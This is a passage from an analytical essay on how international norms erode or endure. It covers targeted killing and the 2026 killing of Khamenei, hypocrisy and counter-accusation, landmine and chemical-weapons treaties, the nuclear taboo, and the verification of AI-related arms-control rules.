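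Pratt argues in *Norm transformation and the institutionalization of targeted killing in the US* that the prohibition changed rather than disappeared, as practitioners adopted new conventions, technologies and bureaucratic structures. Drones were especially important. Earlier presidents had rejected plans to kill terrorists partly because the plans would probably fail. In 1999 a surveillance drone spotted bin Laden in Afghanistan, but the military needed five hours to prepare a missile strike and he got away. Armed drones removed that delay and put no American pilots at risk.

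The government also needed the public to accept the killings. Banka and Quinn call the way this happened "quasi-secrecy", and divide it into four stages:

1. The government changes its policy in secret, as Bush did in September 2001.
2. Journalists report the practice, but officials will not confirm it. The first strike away from a battlefield killed six people in Yemen in November 2002. A senior official praised it on television, and then almost ten years passed before another discussed such a killing on the record.
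3. Officials leak flattering details while keeping the programme classified. In 2011 the columnist David Ignatius reported that the White House would talk to him about drones only when the coverage would stress their precision.
4. If opposition stays weak, the government admits the practice and defends it in part. John Brennan, Barack Obama's counterterrorism adviser, did this in April 2012.

By then the killings were routine. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under Obama, though some hit unidentified people whose behaviour looked suspicious. In a 2012 poll, 83 percent of Americans supported Obama's policy.

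The poll does not show that secrecy produced the support. Frightened Americans might have backed the strikes from the start if Bush had defended them openly. His administration's torture of prisoners also came to light through leaks, but torture never became as accepted as targeted killing. Banka and Quinn still conclude that quasi-secrecy made targeted killing acceptable in this case, though not that it was the only possible way or that it would always work. The case does show that a practice can become accepted despite secrecy. People who had read about drone strikes for years probably assumed that someone had already settled whether the strikes were legal.

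The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz compared the American norms against torture and assassination in *How Norms Die* (2014) and argued that democracy protects such norms less than one might expect. Elections may be part of the reason, because a president who gives up a way of killing terrorists risks being blamed for the next attack, while the foreigners who die in drone strikes have no vote.

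### Human Rights Watch changes its aim

Foreign opinion shifted in May 2011, when American forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan. Betcy Jose points out in *Not completely the new normal* that the United States used much the same legal arguments as before, but this time the response was mostly celebration or silence. The United Nations had often criticised targeted killing, yet its Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, said he was "very much relieved." Even Human Rights Watch said it did not have enough information to judge whether the killing was lawful.

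The organisation then focused on limiting the practice. It wanted the CIA to stop carrying out strikes, and it rejected the American claim to be at war with al-Qaeda wherever its members were. After a December 2013 strike on a Yemeni wedding procession that may have killed 12 civilians, it challenged the argument that targeted killing spares bystanders.

Human Rights Watch had some success in 2016, when Obama released casualty figures and ordered future presidents to publish them every year. But Donald Trump revoked that requirement in 2019, which he could do without Congress because it was an executive order. The Church Committee had wanted a law on assassination because a later president could revoke an order in the same way.

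### Soleimani and Khamenei

In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general in charge of Iran's foreign military operations, near Baghdad airport. Men on earlier target lists had mostly belonged to armed groups, but Soleimani was a senior official of a recognised state. The Trump administration first said he had been planning an imminent attack, and later that he had "American blood on his hands." Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, concluded that the strike was illegal. Britain, France and Germany issued a joint statement about regional stability that did not mention the killing.

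*Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (Duroy and Trenta, 2026) describes Khamenei's death as a rupture because neither the United States nor Israel had directly killed a sitting head of state before. It also stresses that officials from both governments talked about Khamenei's record and the skill of their intelligence services but gave no credible legal basis for the killing. The table shows how American explanations changed.

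| Target | Position | What officials admitted | Main public justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidel Castro, 1960s | National leader | Nothing | None |
| Muammar Gaddafi, 1986 | National leader | The raid, but not that he was its target | Self-defence |
| Qaed al-Harethi, 2002 | Member of al-Qaeda | One official praised the strike; the rest stayed silent | None |
| Osama bin Laden, 2011 | Leader of al-Qaeda | Everything important, at once | Self-defence in an armed conflict |
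| Qassem Soleimani, 2020 | General | That Trump had ordered it | An imminent attack, then his record |
| Ali Khamenei, 2026 | Head of state | That he was the target | His record |

Duroy and Trenta see the move from legal to moral arguments as dangerous. A critic can rebut a claim of self-defence by showing that no attack was coming, but it is much harder to refute the claim that somebody deserved to die. They conclude that the norm may still have some force, since many states denounce assassination when they are the victims and most legal scholars reject the broadest American and Israeli arguments. But they see little prospect of recovery without sustained protest and coordinated sanctions. Their article appeared two days after the killing, so they could judge only the first reactions.

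### Can a state lawfully kill an enemy leader?

International law has separate rules for when a country may start fighting and what it may target once fighting has begun. In a war, an army may openly attack a leader who commands the enemy's forces, and Khamenei was Iran's commander-in-chief. A defender of the strike could argue that the three countries had been in an armed conflict since the attacks on Iran in June 2025, or that a new one began with the first missile on 28 February.

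An attack can be illegal even if the laws of war allow soldiers to target the person it hits. Duroy and Trenta argue that killing a state official outside an armed conflict breaks the rules on the use of force, sovereignty and human rights, even under the broadest interpretations the United States and Israel have proposed. If a missile strike that kills a leader could itself create the armed conflict that makes the killing lawful, the law would forbid almost no assassinations by missile.

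Some legal limits still seem to restrain the Israeli military. Just Security cites media reports that military lawyers blocked certain strikes on people who had taken part in the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, reasoning that the laws of war permit killing to prevent attacks but not to punish past ones. An army spokesperson seemed to deny the reports. If the lawyers read the law correctly, Khamenei's past actions did not legally justify killing him.

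### Keating's firewall

In 2022 Keating expected targeted killing to remain in use only against violent groups outside the society of states. Keating described that society as a "firewall", which would explain why drones had spread to many countries without assassination becoming generally accepted.

Soleimani's death was already an awkward case for this argument, and Khamenei's is a clear counterexample if Iran belongs to the society of states. Iran is a member of the United Nations and has diplomatic relations with most countries. Keating could reply that the United States and Israel had long treated it as an outlaw. But if a state loses its place in the society of states whenever a powerful enemy calls it an outlaw, the firewall protects only leaders whom powerful states do not want to kill. Spaight made a similar exclusion in 1911, when he counted only violations of the laws of war by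 "civilised" states.

A better defence is that Keating was predicting what most governments would accept. Two governments cannot settle that, so the reactions of the others matter more than the killing itself. Al Majalla's *Assassinations and international relations after the US-Iran War* reports "surprisingly few condemnations." Many governments depend on American trade or protection, and some were probably glad to see Khamenei gone, so their silence need not mean they approve of killing heads of state. But condemning a killing is much easier than imposing sanctions. If states will not condemn even the killing of a head of state, the firewall is weaker than Keating thought.

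### North Korea's reported response

Al Majalla repeats a report in The Telegraph that North Korea changed its constitution in March 2026 because of Khamenei's death. Under the reported change, its forces would automatically launch nuclear weapons if anyone assassinated Kim Jong Un.

This is uncertain. North Korea published the amended text in November, and it matches earlier reports of greater authority for Kim, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) says that this includes authority over nuclear forces. Greater authority, even over nuclear forces, is not an order to avenge Kim's death. North Korea had also passed its law on automatic nuclear strikes in 2022, so its fear of an attack on its leadership predates the war with Iran.

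If the report is accurate, it strengthens the harm explanation. A nuclear reprisal would kill mainly ordinary people, so the public would have as much reason as any president to want the norm restored.

### Did the interests of strong states change?

Ward Thomas argued in 2000 that the norm against assassination served great powers because assassination mainly helped the weak, and that changes in the nature of conflict could undermine it. Much of what followed fits this view. Al-Qaeda had no capital to occupy and no regular army to defeat, so killing its leaders became more attractive. Drones and electronic surveillance then gave the United States and Israel a method of killing that their poorer enemies could not match, and strong states stopped condemning assassination.

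National interest explains the earlier history less well. The United States was a superpower both when it plotted against Castro and when it banned such plots in 1976, and a scandal at home explains the change better than a new strategic interest. Reagan's officials began to weaken the ban long before anyone had an armed drone, and some of their colleagues in the same government disagreed with them. John McMahon, Casey's deputy, remembered the Church inquiry and told Casey that the president could lift the ban or obey it, but could not "have it both ways." Casey won because he had more power within the government.

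Not everyone who carried out the new policy came to see it as normal. Elliot Ackerman, a former CIA officer, wrote that most of his colleagues felt they were violating Executive Order 12333, although government lawyers had told them otherwise. Their discomfort did not stop the strikes, but it is hard to explain if the norm had only ever reflected US interests.

Khamenei's death is also a difficult case for the interest explanation, because American and Israeli leaders still benefit from a rule against killing leaders. John F. Kennedy reportedly rejected assassination because "we would all be targets," and the alleged Iranian plots against Trump after Soleimani's death suggest that this risk is real. Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, may have thought that their bodyguards and intelligence services made reprisal unlikely. In that case, they still had an interest in the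 norm but expected to keep its protection while denying it to an enemy.

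## What hypocrisy does to a norm

Hypocrisy means endorsing a rule while breaking it or excusing friends who break it. Governments that kill an enemy's leader, for example, usually still want other countries to condemn attacks on their own leaders. Some scholars think hypocrisy supports a norm, because a government that hides or excuses a breach concedes that the rule is valid. Others think it weakens the norm, because people stop believing in a rule that its loudest defenders ignore.

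### How hypocrisy can support a norm

The social theorist Jon Elster wrote about "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" in political debate. Publicity, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), "does not eliminate base motives, but forces and induces speakers to hide them." The argument has three steps:

1. An audience will not accept "this benefits me" as a reason, so speakers have to appeal to a general principle.
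2. A speaker who later drops the principle when it becomes inconvenient looks like an opportunist, so the principle limits what he can do next.
3. Some speakers come to believe what they say, because it is uncomfortable to keep saying one thing and thinking another.

At the American constitutional convention of 1787, small states wanted an equal vote for each state and large states wanted votes in proportion to population. Elster points out in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* that both sides appealed to equality. He adds that hypocrites depend on sincere believers, because such appeals would be useless if the public interest never moved anyone.

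The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's suit against the United States for supporting rebels. It held that a state confirms a rule when it defends an apparent breach by appealing to an exception.

But Elster was writing about assemblies, where speakers face the same colleagues every day and voters can remove them. A government can give different reasons in different capitals, and foreigners cannot vote it out. The evidence is mixed even within domestic politics. Daniel Naurin studied industry lobbyists in the European Union and found that speaking in public, if anything, made them appeal more to self-interest.

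### How hypocrisy can wear a norm down

Finnemore (2009), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, counts hypocrisy among three social limits on a dominant state's power. Because such a state cannot rule by force alone, it needs others to accept its leadership as legitimate, and they may stop if it ignores its own principles.

The United States had nevertheless faced few consequences for its double standards. It pressed other countries to give up nuclear weapons while tacitly accepting Israel's and signing a civilian nuclear deal with India. *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell, 2013) reproduces an essay by Farrell and Finnemore that explains why this did the country little harm. Allies benefited from the American-led order and feared retaliation, so they usually complained in private. Adversaries such as Russia complained openly, but their own records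 made them unconvincing.

Farrell and Finnemore thought leaks would stop the United States from getting away with hypocrisy. Most experts already assumed that the United States hacked Chinese computers, but in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, released documents that confirmed it. China could no longer stay silent without looking weak, and the United States dropped a campaign to shame China over Chinese hacking. American officials wanted to distinguish spying for security from stealing commercial secrets, but Farrell and Finnemore expected other countries to ignore the distinction.

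Later events did not support this very well. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015 Xi Jinping agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would steal commercial secrets online. The United States later accused China of breaking the agreement, but it had still obtained the rule it wanted, with an exemption for its own kind of spying, even though its hypocrisy was public.

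### Three centuries of broken sovereignty

Hypocrisy can also last for centuries without destroying a norm. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, describes sovereignty as "organized hypocrisy", meaning that rulers endorse the principle that outsiders should not interfere in a state's affairs, then interfere anyway. Krasner finds that every major peace treaty from Westphalia in 1648 to Dayton in 1995 violated the sovereign state model in some way.

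Krasner gives two reasons why rulers break norms they endorse. They answer to several audiences and endorse norms that conflict, such as human rights and non-intervention. And when a principle conflicts with power or interest, rulers usually put power or interest first, because no authority above states can enforce the principle.

But counting breaches misses part of what the norm of sovereignty does. It also settles who can sign treaties and sit in the United Nations, and an invaded country keeps both rights. In *Sovereignty*, Krasner accepts that leaders have usually followed the rule about which states to recognise. A norm can therefore shape international politics even if it fails to prevent much of the conduct it forbids.

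### People who only pretend to oppose gas

Ordinary people can be hypocrites about norms too. Those who support using chemical weapons may lie to a pollster if they think others would disapprove. A list experiment, a common type of survey experiment according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, can estimate how many lie.

Suppose researchers show half of their respondents three harmless policies and ask only how many they support. The other half see the same three plus the use of chemical weapons in war. If the first group supports 1.50 policies on average and the second 1.75, about 25 percent must support using chemical weapons, although no individual has admitted it. If only 10 percent say so when asked directly, the other 15 percent are hiding their opinion.

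Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, ran three such experiments and found that between 10 and 17 percent of Americans hid their support. In their summary for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022), they estimate that about 15 percent of Americans support chemical warfare secretly and about 10 percent openly, so roughly a quarter would accept it. These estimates are less precise than direct questions would give, because opinions on the other policies add noise. They also depend on people counting honestly.

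People hide an opinion only if they expect disapproval, so the norm evidently has some force. In the First World War, Germany openly admitted using gas and argued that it was more humane than other weapons. Blair and colleagues think today's insincere support for the norm is better than such an open defence of gas. But people who secretly disagree with the norm can still vote for a candidate who shares their view, and more people might join them after a shock like the attacks of 11 September 2001.

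Leaders hide their views too. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, called the use of chemical weapons "despicable" although he had authorised it. Russia denied poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent, and Vladimir Putin publicly endorsed the norm against chemical weapons. About half of Russians doubt that the poisoning happened, so a denial can protect both the norm and the poisoner.

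### Answering criticism with a counter-accusation

A government accused of breaking a norm can point out that its critic has done the same thing, instead of denying the charge. This tactic, often called whataboutism, helped the German admiral Karl Dönitz at the Nuremberg trials. His lawyer presented evidence that the United States Navy had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare. The judges upheld the submarine rules and found that Dönitz had broken them, but did not count this towards his sentence.

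Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested the tactic on 2,452 American adults in 2021. Respondents read two invented stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a French presidential candidate. In the other, a foreign government abused refugees in detention centres. In both, the United States criticised the government and promised to punish it. The survey randomly varied whether the accused country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, and whether it declined to comment, denied the charge or accused the United States in return.

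The table shows how each kind of counter-accusation changed Americans' opinions, in percentage points, compared with no comment.

| American misdeed in the reply | Approval of the American criticism | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 | −10 |
| Similar but decades old | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | −7 | No clear change |

It made little difference whether the reply came from Germany or Russia, perhaps because the audience was judging its own country's record. In a second experiment with 3,200 people, Chow and Levin added responses from the American government. None of them helped in the election story, including the claim that American interference had promoted democracy. In the refugee story, admitting fault and describing reforms won back 11 points of approval, and citing America's wider record of helping refugees won back eight.

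Real counter-accusations may work less well than those in the experiments, where the stories said that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the charge. The experiments also measured support for American criticism and sanctions, not support for the rule itself. One respondent who objected to the criticism wrote "Lead by example", which does not defend abusing refugees. Doubts about American sincerity explained about 32 percent of the fall in approval, while the belief that the two countries were morally equal explained only about 5 percent. Counter-accusation seems to discredit the critic more than the norm, but a norm may not restrain anyone for long if no one can credibly criticize violations.

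Newer studies measure support for the norm itself, and their results depend on the audience. In *The transnational impacts of American discrimination against minorities*, Gruffydd-Jones found that news of such discrimination lowered support for minority rights in India and made Indians less concerned about minorities at home. The effect may differ in authoritarian states. Gruffydd-Jones's *Call Me By Your Name* argues that when these states' propaganda attacks American violations, it can draw attention to human rights norms that their censors normally suppress.

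Criticising other countries can also change public opinion at home. In experiments reported in *How does shaming human rights violators abroad shape attitudes at home*, Americans who read that their government had condemned abuses abroad thought it more committed to human rights. They also became slightly more willing to accept violations in the United States.

### When each claim holds

Elster and Finnemore can both be right, because the effect of hypocrisy on a norm depends heavily on whether the violator hides what it did, what excuse it gives and how others respond.

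A government that breaks a norm in secret avoids setting a public example, as long as the secret holds. Partial secrecy is riskier for the norm. In the case of American targeted killing, it gave the public years to get used to the practice.

A plausible legal excuse may do more lasting damage to a norm than an obvious lie. Evidence can disprove a denial, but it is harder to answer a government that admits the act and claims the rule does not cover it. In one set of survey experiments, statements by an international organisation fully cancelled the effect of a government's denial but worked less well against the claim that a rule did not apply. The International Court of Justice was right that such a claim acknowledges the rule, but if others accept the claim, the rule covers less.

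Protest shows other governments that an excuse for a violation has failed, while silence suggests that they could use it too. The table applies these conditions to four violations.

| Violation | Hidden or open | Excuse | Reaction | Effect on the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German gas attack, 1915 | Open | Gas was humane, and the ban covered only projectiles | Protest, then imitation | Collapsed for the rest of the war |
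| Syrian gas attacks from 2013 | Denied | None, and Assad endorsed the norm | Wide condemnation | Damaged, but few governments followed |
| Killing of Osama bin Laden, 2011 | Open | Self-defence in an armed conflict | Mostly celebration or silence | Covered less than before |
| Killing of Ali Khamenei, 2026 | Open | His record | Few condemnations | Weakened, though it is too early to say how far |

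The four cases suggest a pattern but are too few to show which condition matters most. The German case shows that protest is not enough to uphold a norm if the protesters then break it themselves. Britain condemned Germany's gas attack at Ypres in April 1915 and used gas itself that September.

### Two governments condemn each other's export controls

On 9 October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the products' value. Rare earths are metals used in electronics and weapons. China said it would review exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses case by case. Donald Trump called the policy "a moral disgrace".

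The American chip controls of 2022 also bound foreign companies whose chips were made with American technology. China had condemned those controls as an abuse of national security, then cited national security to justify its own. Both governments had denounced the kind of controls they used themselves.

Both governments defended their controls. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, denied that China's rule was proportionate retaliation, because it affected every country. American controls usually apply to a foreign product only if American content makes up at least a quarter of its value, or if American technology helped to make it, though for some chip-making machines any American content is enough. China's commerce ministry called its measures lawful and accused the United States of double standards, saying the American control list had more than 3,000 items and China's only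 about 900.

The American defence has some merit, since a threshold of 0.1 percent could have affected far more ordinary trade. But both governments acted openly and gave the same excuse, and each could dismiss the other's protest by pointing to similar recent conduct. Under these conditions, hypocrisy should weaken a norm. In November 2025 China suspended its rule for a year, and the United States suspended a recent extension of its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. They had agreed to a truce, but not to any limit on using supply chains to control other countries' access to AI. If a smaller country proposed such a limit, the two most important governments would already have argued for exemptions.

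### The Pentagon's two suppliers

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic looks like the kind of hypocrisy that excuses a friend for what it punishes in others. The department punished Anthropic for its limits on military use and then, according to OpenAI, accepted similar limits from OpenAI.

The department could reply that only Anthropic wanted the power to refuse a lawful use. If OpenAI's contract leaves that decision to the government, the department would have applied one rule to both companies. The charge of hypocrisy would then mostly fail.

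Elster's argument fits this case better than it fits the dispute over export controls. The department said it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic ruled out. If it later pursued either, critics could quote that assurance, and the department would have to deny what it was doing or explain the change. This is a weak restraint, because a future defence secretary could disown the statement or define "mass surveillance" narrowly, and secrecy could prevent anyone from noticing a breach.

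Companies can also face counter-accusations. When AI developers complain about distillation, authors can point out that the same developers used their books without permission. The developers answer that learning from published text is fair use, while distillation breaks a contract. Courts may accept that distinction, but Chow and Levin's results suggest that the public will be harder to convince, because the two practices are similar and both are recent.

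## Why some norms outlast the interests that made them

The norm of sovereignty has lasted more than three centuries, even though states have violated it while claiming to respect it. The 1899 ban on gas shells collapsed within sixteen years. Political scientists have several explanations for why some norms survive and others don't. The norms against landmines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons are good tests of these explanations, because some government has recently abandoned, broken or threatened to break each one.

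### Explanations for durability

In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) think the kind of dispute matters most to whether a norm lasts. Governments can accept a rule but dispute its application to a particular case, or they can dispute its validity because they think the rule itself is wrong. Disputes over application are normal, because drafters can't foresee every situation, and they can make the rule clearer. In 2008, after a cyclone hit Myanmar and its military rulers refused foreign aid, France's foreign minister invoked the "responsibility to protect", under which other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. The debate that followed established that the principle does not generally cover natural disasters.

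Disputes over a norm's validity are more dangerous to it. The International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling in 1982, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped, partly because the United States threatened sanctions. But some whaling countries came to reject the ban itself, arguing that they could hunt plentiful species sustainably. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

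*International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later comparison of six norms, supports this distinction. In its four modern cases, governments began to dispute a norm's validity when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly. The relative power of the challengers mattered more in the two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade. The modern cases suggest that AI rules could face similar disputes, since about a hundred states belong to none of the main governance initiatives.

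Panke and Petersohn (2016) argue in *Norm challenges and norm death* that when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders, a precise norm dies if its wider setting is changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to suit the new conditions. If the norm is vague and its setting is stable, the challengers only narrow it. The American ban on assassination roughly fits the second pattern because officials narrowed an undefined term, although its setting was hardly stable after the attacks of 2001.

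Norms may also protect one another. *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters* (Lantis and Wunderlich, 2018) compares nuclear disarmament, which belongs to the non-proliferation system, with the assassination ban, which has no such system, and concludes that these wider structures help norms last. A nuclear state that openly renounced disarmament would give other states a reason to renounce non-proliferation, which the nuclear state wants to keep. So far, however, the system has done more to preserve the promise of disarmament than to bring disarmament about.

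Percy and Sandholtz think that scholars have declared too many norms dead. In their view, the norms on mercenaries, submarine warfare, torture and declarations of war have become obsolete, changed or given way to other norms. However, they count a norm as dead only if it no longer exists in any form, which is a very strict test. By that test, the submarine rules survived the Second World War, although they did little to protect the crews of merchant ships. Kutz's more useful point in *How Norms Die* is that a norm can lie latent and then revive. The ban on gas did so after 1918.

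### States near Russia leave two treaties

In July 2024 Lithuania's parliament voted by 103 to 1 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty that bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. According to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*, the defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, said such treaties matter "when all countries adhere to them" and that Russia was the problem. The exit took effect on 6 March 2025.

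Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty as well. The three Baltic states gave notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. Each country's exit took effect six months after its notice, ending with Poland's on 20 February 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

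They argued that mines slow an attacker and channel troops towards the defender's artillery. Russian minefields had helped to blunt Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. They also had a legal reason to hurry, which *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) explains. A member at war cannot leave the treaty until the war ends, so Ukraine was still bound by it, and its neighbours left while they still lawfully could. This rule stops members from dropping the ban when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gave some of them a reason to leave in peacetime.

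Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. At their meeting that December, the other members rejected this, saying that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They only expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. Canada, which leads NATO's force in Latvia, regretted the exits but blamed Russia. Members of the cluster munitions treaty responded similarly to Lithuania's exit, which a *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan* (2026) lists among "troubling developments".

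The distinction between validity and application only partly fits these cases. The departing states objected to giving up landmines while Russia kept them, without claiming that mines were harmless, so they challenged the ban's validity under one condition. Ukraine's claim was closer to a dispute over application, but it would have damaged the ban more if other members had accepted it, because any member could then have dropped the ban on the first day of a war, when it matters most. The size of a claimed exception can therefore matter as much as whether the dispute is about validity or application.

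Panke and Petersohn's theory explains the exits better. The landmine ban is precise, so these states could not reinterpret it when their security worsened. But the norm has not disappeared. More than 160 states are still in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia, though its border is much shorter than Finland's. According to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026), the five countries that recently used cluster munitions were Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which belonged to the cluster munition treaty.

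Both treaties have held best where states give up little by complying, as the interest explanation predicts. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). MAG, a charity that clears mines, reports that half of the casualties were children. These casualties did not persuade the five states to stay, but their own minefields had not caused them, and the states may believe that a Russian invasion would kill more of their civilians than mines would.

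The treaty has at least made it harder to go back to using mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. A government that changes its mind has to buy or make new ones, as Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to do.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, possessing or using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces it with its own inspectors and laboratories. Members declare their stockpiles, and by July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of everything declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. A member can request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

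In August 2013 Syrian forces killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia then helped arrange for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and hand over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But the government had not declared everything. It dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical that the treaty bans only as a weapon, and used sarin again in April 2017. The United States responded with 59 cruise missiles. That November, Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had blamed Syria.

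The OPCW could act without Russia's consent because its members can decide by a two-thirds majority. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia could have blocked both decisions in a body that works by consensus, like the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This supports Lantis and Wunderlich's view that institutions help a norm survive, although the OPCW's response took years and did not stop the attacks. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW reported more than 100 sites that might have been part of his programme, several times as many as he had declared.

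Assad never claimed a right to use gas, so his government did not dispute the norm's validity. Most other governments continued to call gas attacks violations, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann treat as the main sign of a stable norm. But Assad's government was a fairly weak challenger, and it is less clear that the norm would survive if a great power came to believe that gas could win a major war.

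### Nuclear weapons: taboo or deterrence?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence explains this easily when both sides have nuclear weapons, but less easily when only one does. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan or Britain against Argentina in 1982. Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo that grew after Hiroshima. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would have to destroy the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons. Tannenwald argues that fear of public and foreign opinion then helped keep Eisenhower from using the weapons in Korea.

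Deterrence theorists reply that an enemy without nuclear weapons may have an ally that has them. A nuclear attack could also set a precedent that endangers the attacker later. In some of these wars, nuclear weapons would have had few suitable targets. Any of these reasons could have been enough, so we cannot tell from eighty years of non-use which one mattered most.

Small, accurate nuclear weapons could help distinguish between the explanations for why leaders hold back. Leaders who want to avoid killing many civilians might consider a weapon that kills few, but its size should not matter to leaders who find using any nuclear weapon unthinkable. Surveys suggest that much of the American public is somewhere in between. If leaders fear retaliation, it is unclear whether a smaller weapon would change their decision, since a small strike might provoke a small reply or start an escalation that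 nobody can stop.

The stigma against nuclear weapons has outlasted some of the interests behind it. In 1950 the Soviet Union, which then had only a few nuclear bombs, backed a worldwide petition to ban them. It later built the world's largest arsenal, but it did not try to make nuclear attacks acceptable. Russia has repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Yet in November 2022 it joined a G20 declaration that called both their use and the threat of it "inadmissible".

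### Features of durable norms

| Feature | Chemical weapons | Landmines | Nuclear non-use | Assassination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundary | Mostly, but chlorine is legal in industry | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspection | International inspectors | Mainly members' reports and campaigners' research | Use would be obvious | None |
| Staff and budget | Large international organisation | Small support unit | None for non-use itself | None |
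| Military training | Most armies train only for defence | Most members' armies have stopped training with them | Strict launch procedures | Forbids treachery but allows targeting commanders |
| Reciprocity | Weak, since few states have gas | Missing near Russia | Strong between nuclear states | Weak if a state thinks its leaders are safe |
| Cost to strong states | Low | Moderate | Low so far | Higher since drones made killing easier |
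| **Record** | Survived violations in Syria | Lost five members | No use since 1945 | Narrowed and broken |

No single feature is essential to a norm's survival. Nuclear non-use has no inspectors of its own, but it has lasted because a violation would be unmistakable and might bring retaliation. The landmine ban has a clear boundary and regular meetings, but it lost members who could not count on other states to reciprocate.

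Strong states lose little by following some rules. This is the feature most likely to mislead about whether a norm will last, because such a rule may last only until someone has a reason to break it. Staff, inspections and military habits matter most when states are tempted to break the rule. Strong states lose little by following most AI restrictions, and those restrictions lack these other supports.

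| Feature | Human control of nuclear launches | CCW principles on autonomous weapons | EU bans on civilian uses | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundary | Only for fully automatic launch | No | For some uses | Yes, but officials often change it |
| Inspection | None | None | Regulators can investigate | Some checks on buyers |
| Staff and budget | None | A few officials who support meetings | EU and national regulators | Commerce Department |
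| Military training | Existing launch procedures | Differs between armies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Reciprocity | Possible, but hard to confirm | Weak | Not needed | None, and China retaliates |
| Cost to strong states | Low | Low | Low, since security services are exempt | Low for the government, high for Nvidia |

The EU has the strongest institutions, but it exempted the security services that would be hardest to control. The promises about nuclear launches are the most clearly defined, at least for a machine that launches on its own. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect fewer disputes over a precise ban than over a vague duty to act, so a rule against automatic launch should be easier to maintain than a promise to use military AI responsibly.

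### Why software is hard to inspect

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve each attack by a drone. An inspector reads the drone's software and finds that it cannot fire without approval, but the army could install a different version the next day. To detect this, the inspector could record a fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Later inspectors could check the fingerprint without reading the software again, which would protect most of the army's secrets.

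But the army could keep a second version of the software elsewhere and install it when war began. Inspectors could require sealed computers that log every update, but they would have to check thousands of cheap drones, and an army would worry that the seals might help an enemy disable the drones. Even a perfect log would show only that someone pressed a button, which an operator could do forty times in a minute. A chemical weapons inspector has an easier job, because sarin leaves traces that a laboratory can find weeks later.

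Rules on training large models may be easier to verify, because training takes many specialised chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, draws on a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit that would work roughly like this:

1. States declare their large data centres and account for the advanced chips in them.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training.
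3. Inspectors collect the records from a random sample of chips.
4. The developer shows that the records match a training run that the treaty allows.

If a company secretly used 500 of its 10,000 chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 60 chips would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. But the sample would include none of them if the company kept them in an undeclared building. Nuclear inspectors once had the same problem because they concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb before governments strengthened the system. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, all of which followed weaker ones.

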